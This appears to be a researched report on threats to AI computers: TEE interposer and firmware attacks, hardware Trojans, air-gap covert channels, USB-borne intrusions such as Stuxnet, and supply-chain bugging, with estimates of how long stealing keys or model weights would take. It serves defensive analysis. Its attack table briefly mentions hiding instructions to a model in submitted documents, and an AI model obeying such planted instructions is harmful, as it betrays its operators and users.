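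In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In a 2021 Intel paper, Johnson and colleagues wrote that most owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers that they needn't trust the owner, but the protections they listed don't work against an owner with an interposer. Goodin found that chipmakers and many of their customers recommend TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a top threat. Goodin also counted more than a dozen other organizations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false.

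But years earlier, the vendors had published threat models that excluded such attacks. A TEE that fails against an interposer can still stop an intruder who has taken over the operating system, which may be the more likely kind of attack on a well-guarded data center.

Repairing the physical weakness would be expensive. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors. Its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 servers have an optional integrity check that helps against Battering RAM's redirected addresses, but Intel lists both among the processors that TEE.fail affects. The check detects altered data, so it cannot stop an eavesdropper who only reads it. Programmers can hide repeated values by putting a changing counter into each block before encryption. In the researchers' proposed version, the counter fills half of every block, which doubles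 the memory needed and would be a heavy burden for a large AI model. As of September 2026, Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Because of these exclusions, the machine's owner has to provide the missing protection, with guards or with distance. Customers then need to know who has the machine. Intel addresses this with a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, described in the draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors by having the owner sign each chip's identity number. In his tests, checking the signature added about five milliseconds to an attestation.

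A satellite owner's signature, like Space Fabric's registered serial numbers, would be just as valid if the computer never flew. Intel's software makes these signed statements valid for five years by default, which is as long as many satellites last. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, can ask its members to inspect a machine in person. A member could watch engineers seal a chip into a satellite, but couldn't check on it after launch.

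### Attacks that need no hands

An attacker can extract some of the same secrets with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers used a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its built-in security processor. They then exploited faulty access controls to read the secret behind the chip's attestations from its fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently.

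An intruder with deep enough access to a satellite's computer could do the same. An update might fix the flaw, but it can't change a secret burned into fuses, and recovery would be harder in orbit because nobody can go up to replace the processor.

### Changes inside the chip

An inspector might find an interposer because it is a separate object. But a manufacturer, or someone who has infiltrated one, could alter the processor itself. Engineers call such a hidden change a hardware Trojan.

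*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) shows how small a useful hardware backdoor can be. It describes an attacker in the chip factory who modifies a finished design by adding a few transistors and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge whenever a neighboring wire switches on or off. In normal use, the wire switches so rarely that the charge leaks away. A program written for the purpose switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then changes the bit that determines whether a program has full privileges.

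The team had a working processor made with this circuit inside. The attack succeeded, and a varied set of ordinary test programs never triggered it. The trigger circuit can be as small as a single logic gate, a basic building block that a chip contains many thousands or millions of. But the researchers chose a simple open-source processor they understood thoroughly. Finding the right wire in an AI chip, and space beside it, would take more work.

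Testing a chip by running programs on it is therefore a poor way to find a Trojan. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) instead photographed four chips with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the design files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer manufacturing generations, where a smaller number means finer structures. One group had secretly made 40 small changes to the design files to create the mismatches that a Trojan would cause. The other group found 37 of them, and the three it missed were all in the 28-nanometer chip.

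This result favors the defenders, with some reservations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million cells, the standard blocks from which designers assemble a chip. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would give more than 300,000 alarms to check. All the misses came from the 28-nanometer chip, the finest in the test, and AI processors have much finer structures. The comparison also assumes that nobody tampered with the design files, because a Trojan added before the design went to the factory would appear in both the files and the pictures.

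Taking the pictures destroys the chip, so an owner can inspect only a sample. A sample may be enough to detect a change like A2, which would be in the masks, the stencils used to make every chip in a batch. A swap later in the supply chain might affect only a few chips. If one chip in a hundred were bad, destroying 50 would give about a 40 percent chance of finding a bad one.

The two experiments show that an attacker could hide a useful circuit and that a well-equipped laboratory could find many small changes. Neither involved a Trojan planted in a real attack, and they don't measure how many chips on the market contain one.

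### How a launch changes these attacks

Rezabek and colleagues treat the bus attacks as a reason to move trusted hardware into space, where an attacker would need a spacecraft able to work on circuit boards to fit an interposer. Goodin notes that a government might order a cloud company to carry out a TEE.fail attack on its own servers. Guards couldn't stop this, but the attack would be hard to carry out on a satellite unless the government acted before launch.

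Three minutes of access during assembly or testing could be enough for an attacker to extract a satellite's attestation key. He can then remove his equipment and keep forging the satellite's attestations after launch. Having customers trust only a list of known chips wouldn't help, because the stolen key would belong to a chip on the list. The attacker could also leave behind an interposer like Battering RAM's, which is small and can lie dormant, although it would have to survive the launch and get past inspectors who know what the board should look like.

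Creating new keys in orbit, as SpaceHSM and Space Fabric do, would help against a key stolen earlier. Intel's servers can already delete their shared platform keys and generate new ones, and Sakurai suggests such a reset when an organization puts a machine into service. A satellite's owner might do it after launch instead. Customers would still have to reject the old key, and Intel's registration service would receive a copy of one of the new keys to issue certificates for it.

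Replacing the keys doesn't remove a hardware Trojan. A program can trigger one like A2, so its maker could rent time on the satellite and activate the Trojan remotely if the service let customers run their own code. If the owner became suspicious, the chip in orbit would also be out of reach of the owner's microscope, so it would make sense to keep some chips from the same batch on the ground to examine.

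## Laboratory experiments on leaks from isolated computers

A hardware Trojan or a malicious program in an air-gapped computer needs a covert channel to send out secrets. Researchers have been able to build many such channels because a running computer gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and software can control all four.

### Why running electronics leak

A computer works by switching electric currents on and off. Each change in current sends out radio waves, and the wires and cables act as small antennas. Currents also make the coils and capacitors in a screen or power supply vibrate, sometimes audibly. Its indicator lights blink with activity. The computer draws more power when it works harder, and almost all of that power turns into heat.

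In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the results of a project at the laboratories of PTT, the Netherlands' telephone company. They showed that an eavesdropper could pick up the radio emissions of a computer screen and read the screen's contents on a normal TV receiver.

Armies had known about such leaks for decades. According to the Crypto Museum, an engineer using the 131-B2 cipher machine noticed spikes on an oscilloscope a considerable distance away. They came from relays (electrically operated switches) in the attached teletype. Five relays represented each character, and because they did not all move at once, the spikes revealed the unencrypted message.

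*TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, describes a case from Japan in 1962. An officer inspecting the area within 200 feet (about 60 meters) of his small code room found a carefully hidden antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street.

Military organizations responded by setting the TEMPEST test standards, which limit emissions from equipment, and by shielding devices, rooms and whole buildings. Electronics have changed a great deal since then, but Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, still considered the risk acute for highly sensitive work because researchers had eavesdropped on modern flat-panel screens too. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* adds that faster digital electronics have made the receiving equipment accessible to amateurs.

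### Malware as a transmitter

Van Eck's method picked up whatever the screen was showing. Malware can deliberately vary an emission to encode a message, which makes the emission a covert channel. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has built many such channels.

Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, used a computer's memory as a radio transmitter. His program sent a one by writing to memory continuously for a set time, which made the memory bus radiate, and a zero by pausing. A software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer can program, picked up the difference. At 100 bits a second, the data arrived without errors seven meters away. At 1,000 bits a second, the range fell to three meters, where 2 to 4 percent of the bits were wrong.

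The attack also worked from inside a virtual machine, although heavy memory use by other programs could disrupt it. A server running AI models uses its memory heavily, so it would probably make a worse transmitter than the three desktop computers Guri tested.

In *PowerHammer* (2018), Guri, Zadov and colleagues sent data through a computer's power cable by changing the processor's workload. A sensor on that cable could read 1,000 bits a second, but a sensor at the building's electrical panel, where the currents of many devices mix, could read only 10 bits a second.

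In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), a computer's speakers sent data by ultrasound, playing a tone of 18.5 kilohertz for a zero and 19.5 kilohertz for a one, both too high for most adults to hear. An infected smartwatch decoded the tones and could pass the data on over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. This worked at 5 to 50 bits a second over more than six meters. Apart from cases of total loss, the error rates above zero are all multiples of about one in 24, which suggests that the test messages were very short. The error rates therefore give only a rough idea of how reliable the channel is.

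Some organizations remove the speakers from sensitive computers. In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) produced sound without speakers by displaying black and white rows that made the screen's coils and capacitors vibrate. A microphone two meters away could pick up data encoded in the sound. The pattern can be so dim that the screen looks switched off.

The group has also sent data using keyboard lights (CTRL-ALT-LED) and heat (BitWhisper). In BitWhisper, one computer warms up and the temperature sensor in a neighboring computer detects the change. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) gives BitWhisper's speed as one to eight bits an hour. The channel introduced in that paper switches USB devices on and off, so that a phone stops charging or the light on a mouse goes out, and it carries at most one bit a second.

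*TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University in China, describes the fastest channel. Their malware changes the brightness of pixels too slightly for people to notice, which alters the signal in the video cable and therefore the radio waves the cable gives off. None of 50 volunteers saw a difference on the screen. The malware needs no administrator rights. The channel reached a peak of 8.1 million bits a second at 20 meters, and in a separate test at 10 meters the signal passed through a concrete wall 30 centimeters thick. Outdoors, the team recovered one complete packet of data at 208 meters.

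The table gives the highest rate for each channel and the corresponding distance. The distances for heat, light and mains current come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of earlier work.

| Channel | Carrier | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| BitWhisper | Heat | Temperature sensor in another computer | 0.4 m | 0.002 |
| SmartAttack | Ultrasound | Smartwatch | 6 m | 50 |
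| RAMBO | Radio from memory | Software-defined radio | 3 m | 1,000 |
| PowerHammer | Mains current | Sensor on the power cable | 2 m | 1,000 |
| CTRL-ALT-LED | Keyboard lights | Camera or light sensor | 9 m | 3,330 |
| TrojPix | Radio from a video cable | Software-defined radio | 20 m | 8,100,000 |

### Malware inside and a receiver nearby

All of these experiments start with malware already on the isolated computer and a receiver within range. The researchers don't test how the malware gets there. Choi and colleagues explicitly leave that step out and also assume that the attacker has administrator rights.

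The need for a receiver is becoming less of an obstacle. An employee may unknowingly wear one into the room in the form of an infected watch. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes a way to make a video cable emit signals that ordinary LoRa receivers can decode, at distances up to 87.5 meters or speeds up to 21,600 bits a second. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio technology for devices such as utility meters, so an attacker might be able to use a receiver somebody else had installed nearby. TrojPix reached 208 meters, more than three times the radius that the officer in Japan had to inspect.

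Radio can also carry commands into an isolated computer. In *Talking to the Airgap* (2025), compromised devices with no radio hardware received commands from 20 meters away at 1,000 bits a second, because their circuits picked up the radio waves. An attacker could use this to send new instructions to malware planted months earlier.

The best-known claim that such a channel was used outside a laboratory came in October 2013, when the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware, known as badBIOS, that he said passed data between computers by ultrasound. Nobody has proved that the malware existed. Another researcher linked two laptops 19 meters apart at 20 bits a second that year, which showed that the method was feasible but not that it explained what Ruiu saw.

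Someone who only listens leaves no trace, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that spies never exploit these leaks. But they may seldom need to. The security company ESET reviewed more than 15 publicly documented attack kits for air-gapped networks, and all of them moved data on USB media, as Guri notes in the PIXHELL paper.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The Crypto Museum lists four defenses: distance, shielding, filtering and masking. Distance means keeping receivers away from sensitive machines, and NATO and American standards require separate zones to do this. The zones take up space and cost money, and a ban on watches and phones is hard to enforce.

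Shielding works well against some channels. One millimeter of copper blocked RAMBO's signal, but Guri considers metal enclosures too expensive for wide use. Extra shielding around TrojPix's video cable was much less effective, and the receiver still got at least 91 percent of the bits right. Replacing the cable with optical fiber would remove that source of radio waves. Low-frequency magnetic fields from a processor can pass through a metal enclosure, as Guri's group showed with another channel, ODINI.

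A filter on the power line can remove unwanted signals only at the frequencies it covers. US rules limit the electrical noise that a device may send into the mains at 150 kilohertz and above. The PowerHammer attack works below 24 kilohertz, so a computer that complies with the rules can still leak data this way.

Masking hides the signal in noise. A program that accesses memory at random would disrupt RAMBO, but it would also slow the computer down, and malware with enough privileges could switch the program off. Ultrasonic jamming might interfere with medical and industrial sensors.

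Defenders can also look for malware while it is running. Guri found that monitoring memory for suspicious activity caused many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory constantly. Choi and colleagues recommend logging changes in USB power, which happen much less often. Most of these measures close only one kind of channel, so an owner would need several. Keeping malware off the computer would stop every channel in the table, though not an eavesdropper like van Eck.

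### How long it takes to steal a key or a model

At 1,000 bits a second, malware could send a 256-bit key, a common size for encryption, in about a quarter of a second. With RAMBO's error rate at three meters, 5 to 10 of those bits would arrive wrong, and one wrong bit makes a key useless. The malware could send the key five times, and the attacker could take the majority value for each bit. That would correct nearly all the errors and still take less than two seconds.

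One terabyte of model weights is eight trillion bits. At the same rate, it would take about 250 years.

| Route | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BitWhisper | 0.002 | 36 hours | 127 million years |
| SmartAttack | 50 | 5 seconds | 5,000 years |
| RAMBO | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| TrojPix, peak rate | 8.1 million | under 0.1 milliseconds | 11 days |
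| Satellite downlink | 10 billion | under 0.1 microseconds | 13 minutes |

An isolated computer will therefore tend to leak its keys long before its weights. Some people keep the private keys to their cryptocurrency on air-gapped computers, and anyone who learns such a key can spend the money. According to *BeatCoin* (2018), an attacker could extract one through the power lines in seconds or minutes.

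A stolen 256-bit key may also be enough to get the whole terabyte of weights if the attacker already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from a stolen backup disk or a recording of the upload to a satellite. Using a new key for each upload and erasing it afterwards would make old recordings much less useful.

The weights themselves look less safe from TrojPix than from the older channels. Eleven days is a realistic length for a spying operation, though the theft would take longer in practice. The team needed 41.6 seconds to send a 10-megabyte file over 10 meters, and at that speed a terabyte would take about a month and a half. The attack also needs a connected monitor and stops whenever somebody uses the computer. AI servers usually run without monitors, so their weights are still hard to steal this way. But TrojPix was 27 times as fast as the previous record in the team's comparison, so defenders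 shouldn't rely on the other channels staying slow.

### Why the downlink matters more in orbit

A satellite is a poor target for most of these attacks because the receiver would be too far away. Sound can't cross a vacuum, and no building wiring leads to the satellite. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a signal like TrojPix's would be nearly six million times weaker at 500 kilometers than at 208 meters. A large dish could make up for only part of that loss.

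The exception is the shared satellite that Rezabek described, where the attacker may own a neighboring payload. If that payload had its own link to the ground, it could receive data through a channel like RAMBO or, if it shared a power supply with its target, PowerHammer. But none of these experiments took place on a spacecraft.

Malware on an orbital AI computer could more easily send data out through the satellite's ordinary downlink. At 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send, or two to three passes over a ground station if each lasts five to ten minutes. An attacker who used only 1 percent of the capacity to avoid attention would need about 22 hours, which is still much faster than TrojPix at its peak. Shielding can't prevent this because the antenna has to transmit.

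The operator could limit how much data leaves the satellite. A text answer of a thousand words is about six kilobytes, so a terabyte would hold more than 160 million of them, and a satellite that serves only text could manage with a much slower link. The slower link would make the weights harder to steal, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and could still be hidden in a single answer.

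## Cases of malware reaching isolated networks

The covert channels in Guri's experiments work only once malware is on the isolated computer. In nearly all publicly documented intrusions into isolated networks, it got there through a USB drive that somebody plugged in.

In November 2008, the US Army found a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, on two classified networks that are separate from the internet. According to Stilwell's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive*, these were SIPRNet, which carries secret information, and JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence. The worm, agent.btz, had come in on a flash drive that somebody attached to a military laptop. Redmond Channel Partner's *Malware Targets US Military Computers* (2008) cites a report that it affected nearly three-quarters of the computers at the largest American base in Afghanistan.

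Agent.btz wrote a file to every flash drive connected to an infected computer, with details of the machine and a log of its activity, according to MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020). If someone later used the drive on a computer with internet access, the information could get out. The Pentagon responded by banning most portable storage.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, did physical damage. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders) separate the isotope needed for nuclear fuel or weapons from the heavier one. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges and had no internet connection. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the worm, but neither government has acknowledged doing so.

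The American security company Symantec reconstructed the Stuxnet worm's route in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Each copy of the worm carried a record of the machines it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections, the earliest in June 2009, back to five organizations in Iran. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky named the five, which included firms that supplied and programmed industrial control systems. An engineer from such a firm could have unknowingly carried the worm into the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a laptop or USB drive.

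Stuxnet spread on USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. The worm ran as soon as a user opened the drive's folder. From there it spread over the local network through shared folders, a flaw in the Windows printing service and a password that Siemens had built into its control software. It also hid in the project files that engineers use to program controllers. Its developers had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as genuine.

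The attackers had no connection to the plant through which they could update the worm. Infected computers on the same local network compared versions, and older copies replaced themselves with the newest, so one drive carrying a new version could update a whole isolated network.

Stuxnet attacked only controllers whose attached equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz, and it left most of the computers it infected unharmed. The centrifuge motors at Natanz normally ran at 1,064 hertz. After monitoring them for about two weeks, the worm raised this to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which the centrifuge tubes might break, and then restored it. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. It also altered the engineers' programming software so that anyone who inspected a controller's code saw the original instructions.

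An earlier version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, this version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then played them in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens showed a plant running normally.

The usual estimate is that the attack damaged about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, based this on UN inspectors' counts, which showed that Iran had taken six groups of 164 machines out of service around the end of 2009. The counts don't record why, and centrifuges of this type often broke down anyway. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the attack did little to slow the program, since Iran's enrichment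 capacity grew during the same period.

How the worm first got in is also disputed. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz as a mechanic and helped deliver an early version. In 2024, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named a Dutch engineer instead and reported that the malware had been in a water pump. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. Both reports rely on anonymous sources. An insider may have brought in the early version, and contractors may have brought in the later ones, which spread much more aggressively. Symantec's infection records cover only the later versions.

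### The round trip of a USB drive

Most of the known attacks on isolated networks follow the same steps:

1. The attackers infect a computer that has internet access, often through an email attachment.
2. Malware on that computer copies itself to any drive that somebody plugs in.
3. Somebody carries the drive to the isolated network. The malware runs there, either through a flaw in the software or because the user clicks on a disguised file.
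4. The malware sabotages the system, or it collects files and writes them to the drive.
5. Somebody takes the drive back to the connected computer, which sends the files to the attackers and may put new orders on the drive for its next trip.

An espionage group called GoldenJackal automated this exchange. According to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), the group attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019 and used a second set of tools against a government organization in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024.

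At the embassy, the user only had to make the mistake of clicking on a program disguised as a folder. This installed GoldenDealer, which wrote a description of the isolated computer to the drive. When the drive returned to a connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server and received programs to run on the isolated computer. The next time the drive was plugged into the isolated computer, those programs ran without any clicks because GoldenDealer was already active there.

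GoldenDealer also marked the drives. It looked for the word BOOTMGR in a drive's startup area, then replaced the first O with a zero if the computer was connected, or the second O if it was isolated. It exchanged data only after both letters had changed, which limited the exchange to drives that people had used on both kinds of computer.

ESET doesn't know how the group infected the first connected computer, and it never found the component that must have copied files from the isolated computers to the drives. It did find a tool that collected files from the drives on connected computers and sent them to the attackers.

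The record is also incomplete for Ramsay, a toolkit that ESET discovered in 2020. It gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, and some versions attached copies of the malware to programs on removable drives and shared folders. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports that ESET could not determine how Ramsay's operators got the documents out of isolated systems.

### Seventeen attack kits

ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of components that work together) for air-gapped networks. It relied mainly on reports by more than ten organizations and did some of its own analysis to settle technical details. It included only frameworks that had a covert, offline way to communicate between the isolated system and the attacker. All 17 used USB drives to carry the data, and all attacked Windows. ESET found no actual or suspected use of radio, sound or any other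 covert physical channel.

More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which starts programs from a newly inserted drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in shortcut handling over the previous decade. Patches reach isolated computers slowly because somebody has to carry them in, so an old flaw may remain usable there for longer.

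About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to steal. The other frameworks could also receive commands, though usually only a few simple ones, such as to steal files whose names match a pattern.

Some of the frameworks didn't involve a connected computer. ESET concluded that these needed an operator or collaborator on the ground to prepare the drive, run the malware and retrieve the stolen files. This kind of attack could still reach a company that keeps all its computers off the internet, but not a satellite in orbit.

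### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent malware also relies on USB drives. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two of the tools used. VIRUSTASK hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so a user who tries to open a document infects the computer. THUMBSBD then carries commands in and stolen data out in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows Recycle Bin. The analysis doesn't identify an isolated network that the tools breached.

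The evidence for SnakeDisk, a USB worm found in August 2025, is weaker. IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui* attributes it to a China-aligned group and suggests the group may have wanted to reach air-gapped government systems in Thailand. But the worm runs only on machines with a Thai public internet address. A truly isolated computer cannot look up its public address, so this version would probably not run on one.

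Japan's army had a confirmed case of infected USB drives on sensitive systems. Its Middle Army headquarters near Osaka began using a USB stick in April 2024 for earthquake-related work. In February 2025, staff noticed a computer running slowly, and malware was found on the stick. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report, based on leaked documents, that six of eight drives tested were infected and that people had plugged the drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

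The army's own account, published in September 2026, concerns a single USB stick. Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member* reports that a service member brought it in against the rules and that the army could not determine where it came from. The headquarters nevertheless entered it in its equipment register and used it on systems separated from the internet. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reports that staff skipped the virus check required at each use.

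The Defense Ministry says that the malware could only copy itself and that nothing leaked. It has not confirmed Nikkei's report linking the malware to a Chinese group. If the ministry is right, an old, simple worm got past the air gap without anyone directing it there. More capable malware could have entered on the same USB stick.

### Why isolated networks keep using drives

ESET describes removing or disabling all USB ports as the ultimate protection against infection by USB drive but acknowledges that some organizations can't do this, according to Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks*. Engineers had to program even the isolated controllers at Natanz, and isolated networks also need security updates, new data, repairs and a way to get results to the people who use them.

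Removing the ports would only change what carries data across the gap. Data could still cross on a CD, on a technician's laptop or through a person typing. Typing is the safest of these because people can read what they enter, but a Windows update is too large to type in. Anything that can hold a whole update also has plenty of room for malware.

US Air Force pilots switched from CDs to USB drives for mission planning. They used the same drives on classified and unclassified computers, according to Henkel, a veteran quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*. Staff in Afghanistan bought drives from local shops because that was easier than getting equipment from the United States. Henkel, then 22, said senior officers ignored his warnings.

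Approved storage devices can also carry malware. In September 2011, the Air Force found password-stealing malware on stand-alone systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where it operates drones. The malware was on portable hard drives that the Air Force had approved for moving information between systems, according to Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). The Air Force said that drone operations were not affected.

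### Radio in the laboratory, USB drives in the field

Researchers keep finding new covert channels, most recently SPECTER, reported in October in Ahmed's *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (2026). But the known intrusions relied on drives and the people who carried them. Either attackers prefer drives, or investigators are bad at detecting other methods.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer drives. A radio channel like RAMBO can send data out, but the attacker still needs another way to get the malware in. A drive can do both, and it needs no receiver nearby. It is also faster. Sending ten megabytes of documents at 1,000 bits a second would take about 22 hours, whereas someone can copy them to a drive in about a second and carry it out.

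But the record is also biased toward methods that leave files behind. Security companies discover much of the malware they find through reports that their products send automatically from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. Several of the 17 frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. Espionage software can stay hidden for a long time regardless of isolation. GoSerpent, which targets government secrets, went unnoticed for about five years (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets*).

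Three of the 17 malware frameworks on ESET's list are known only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. ESET never found a working copy of any of them. Since these three came to light only through a leak, the true number of frameworks is probably well above 17.

Those three tools all used USB drives, and the information about them came from the attacker's own files, so it didn't depend on anyone catching the malware. Three tools from one agency are a small sample, but they suggest that attackers really do prefer USB drives.

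The other 14 add less certainty than they seem to. Even if all 17 were a random sample of such malware, the true share using radio or sound could be as high as 16 percent, because a sample of 17 would still contain none about one time in twenty at that share. ESET's sample wasn't random, so the share could be higher.

ESET's definition also leaves out cases without malware, such as an employee who copies files to a disk and walks out with it. The review therefore provides little evidence of how often people steal data from isolated networks by hand.

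Nobody can calculate from these cases how often an air gap works. If a virus scan catches an infected drive before anyone uses it, the organization has little reason to publish a report. Nobody knows how many intrusions remain undiscovered, and victims may not disclose those they find. Japan's army had known about its infected drives for more than a year when Nikkei reported on them.

ESET says that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that only advanced espionage groups have built frameworks for it. An air gap therefore probably keeps out most criminals, who have easier targets. It is much less reliable against a capable adversary, who can wait for someone to carry a drive into the network.

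### What has to reach an isolated AI computer

An AI computer exchanges more data with the outside world than a centrifuge controller does. Its owner has to update the model and fix software bugs, users send prompts and expect answers, and engineers need logs to diagnose failures. Any of this traffic could carry an attack.

| What crosses | Direction | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| New model versions | In | Alter the weights, or add code that runs when the file is loaded |
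| Software patches | In | Insert malware before the developer signs the patch |
| Prompts and documents | In | Exploit a software flaw, or hide instructions to the model in a document |
| Answers | Out | Hide keys or other secrets in ordinary text |
| Logs | Out | Hide stolen data, or attack the computers that read the logs |

Staff at an air-gapped data center on Earth might bring in new models on disks. A thief could use a disk that holds a terabyte of weights to steal that much data without needing a covert channel. Guards could search people as they leave, but they would have to distinguish approved disks from ones with stolen weights on them.

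Nobody can plug a USB drive into a satellite in orbit, so malware would travel over its radio or laser link instead. GoldenJackal had to wait, perhaps for days, for an embassy employee to carry a USB drive back and forth, while malware on a satellite with a constant connection could receive a command and return a result within a second.

A satellite's operator can control its data link more strictly than an office controls its USB ports. The satellite can reject any update without a valid signature and any message that doesn't fit a fixed format, whereas a Windows computer may try to read whatever is on a USB drive. But a signature only shows that somebody had the signing key. Stolen keys made Stuxnet's code look genuine, and an attacker who infects the developer's computers could have malware signed along with the next patch. That malware would arrive by a trusted route, as Stuxnet probably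 did with contractors who had legitimate reasons to be at Natanz.

A one-way link would stop some attacks. If data could only enter, malware could not send the weights out over that link, but it could still sabotage the computer. An outbound-only link would prevent the attacker from using it to send in new malware or orders, although malware already inside could still steal data. An AI service that takes questions and returns answers needs traffic in both directions.

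Sabotage might be harder to notice than theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* describes malware from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into engineering calculations, apparently to slow Iran's nuclear program. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked out its purpose about two decades later. The malware spread over file shares with weak passwords, and there is no evidence that it crossed an air gap. Similar malware on an AI computer could make a model slightly worse at certain tasks while leaving most of its answers correct.

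## Cases of equipment altered before it reached its owner

The attackers behind GoldenJackal and Stuxnet had to get malware into computers that were already in use. Intelligence services have also altered equipment before its owner received it, so that it was compromised from the first day. An air gap or a remote location gives much less protection against this, because the owner installs the altered equipment.

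### Opened on the way

From about 1976 to 1984, the Soviet Union could read much of what staff typed on sixteen IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), Soviet agents most likely bugged the typewriters while Soviet customs held the shipments. A skilled technician needed about half an hour to bug each one.

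These typewriters print with a ball that six metal arms turn to the right character. The Soviets installed new arms that had magnets in their tips and hid a magnetic sensor in a metal bar that ran along the machine. The bug turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored eight codes and sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post. Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than there are letters, so the listeners had to use probabilities to work out the exact text.

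Someone typing five characters a second would have produced only 20 bits a second. A terabyte of model weights would take more than 12,000 years to send at that rate. But the bugs were fast enough for diplomatic documents, and they caught the text before anyone encrypted it.

American inspectors came close to finding the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician X-rayed typewriters that year, but only the motor and parts of the power supply, where he expected a bug to be. The early bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. The Soviets could switch the bugs off remotely during an inspection. The bugs also transmitted in bursts in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, which hid the signals.

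The NSA began a serious search for bugs only after an allied government found a Soviet one in its own embassy in 1983. The Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter. In 1984, the NSA replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped 11 tons of material home, where about 25 people searched it. On July 23, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. His colleagues argued the next morning over whether it was a bug, because some models had memory that could account for extra circuits.

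Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment contained bugs, and inspectors later found ten more bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad. An inspector who fully dismantled ten of the 44 at random would have had about an 81 percent chance of picking at least one with a bug. A modest sample could therefore have exposed the operation years earlier, if the inspectors had recognized the bugs.

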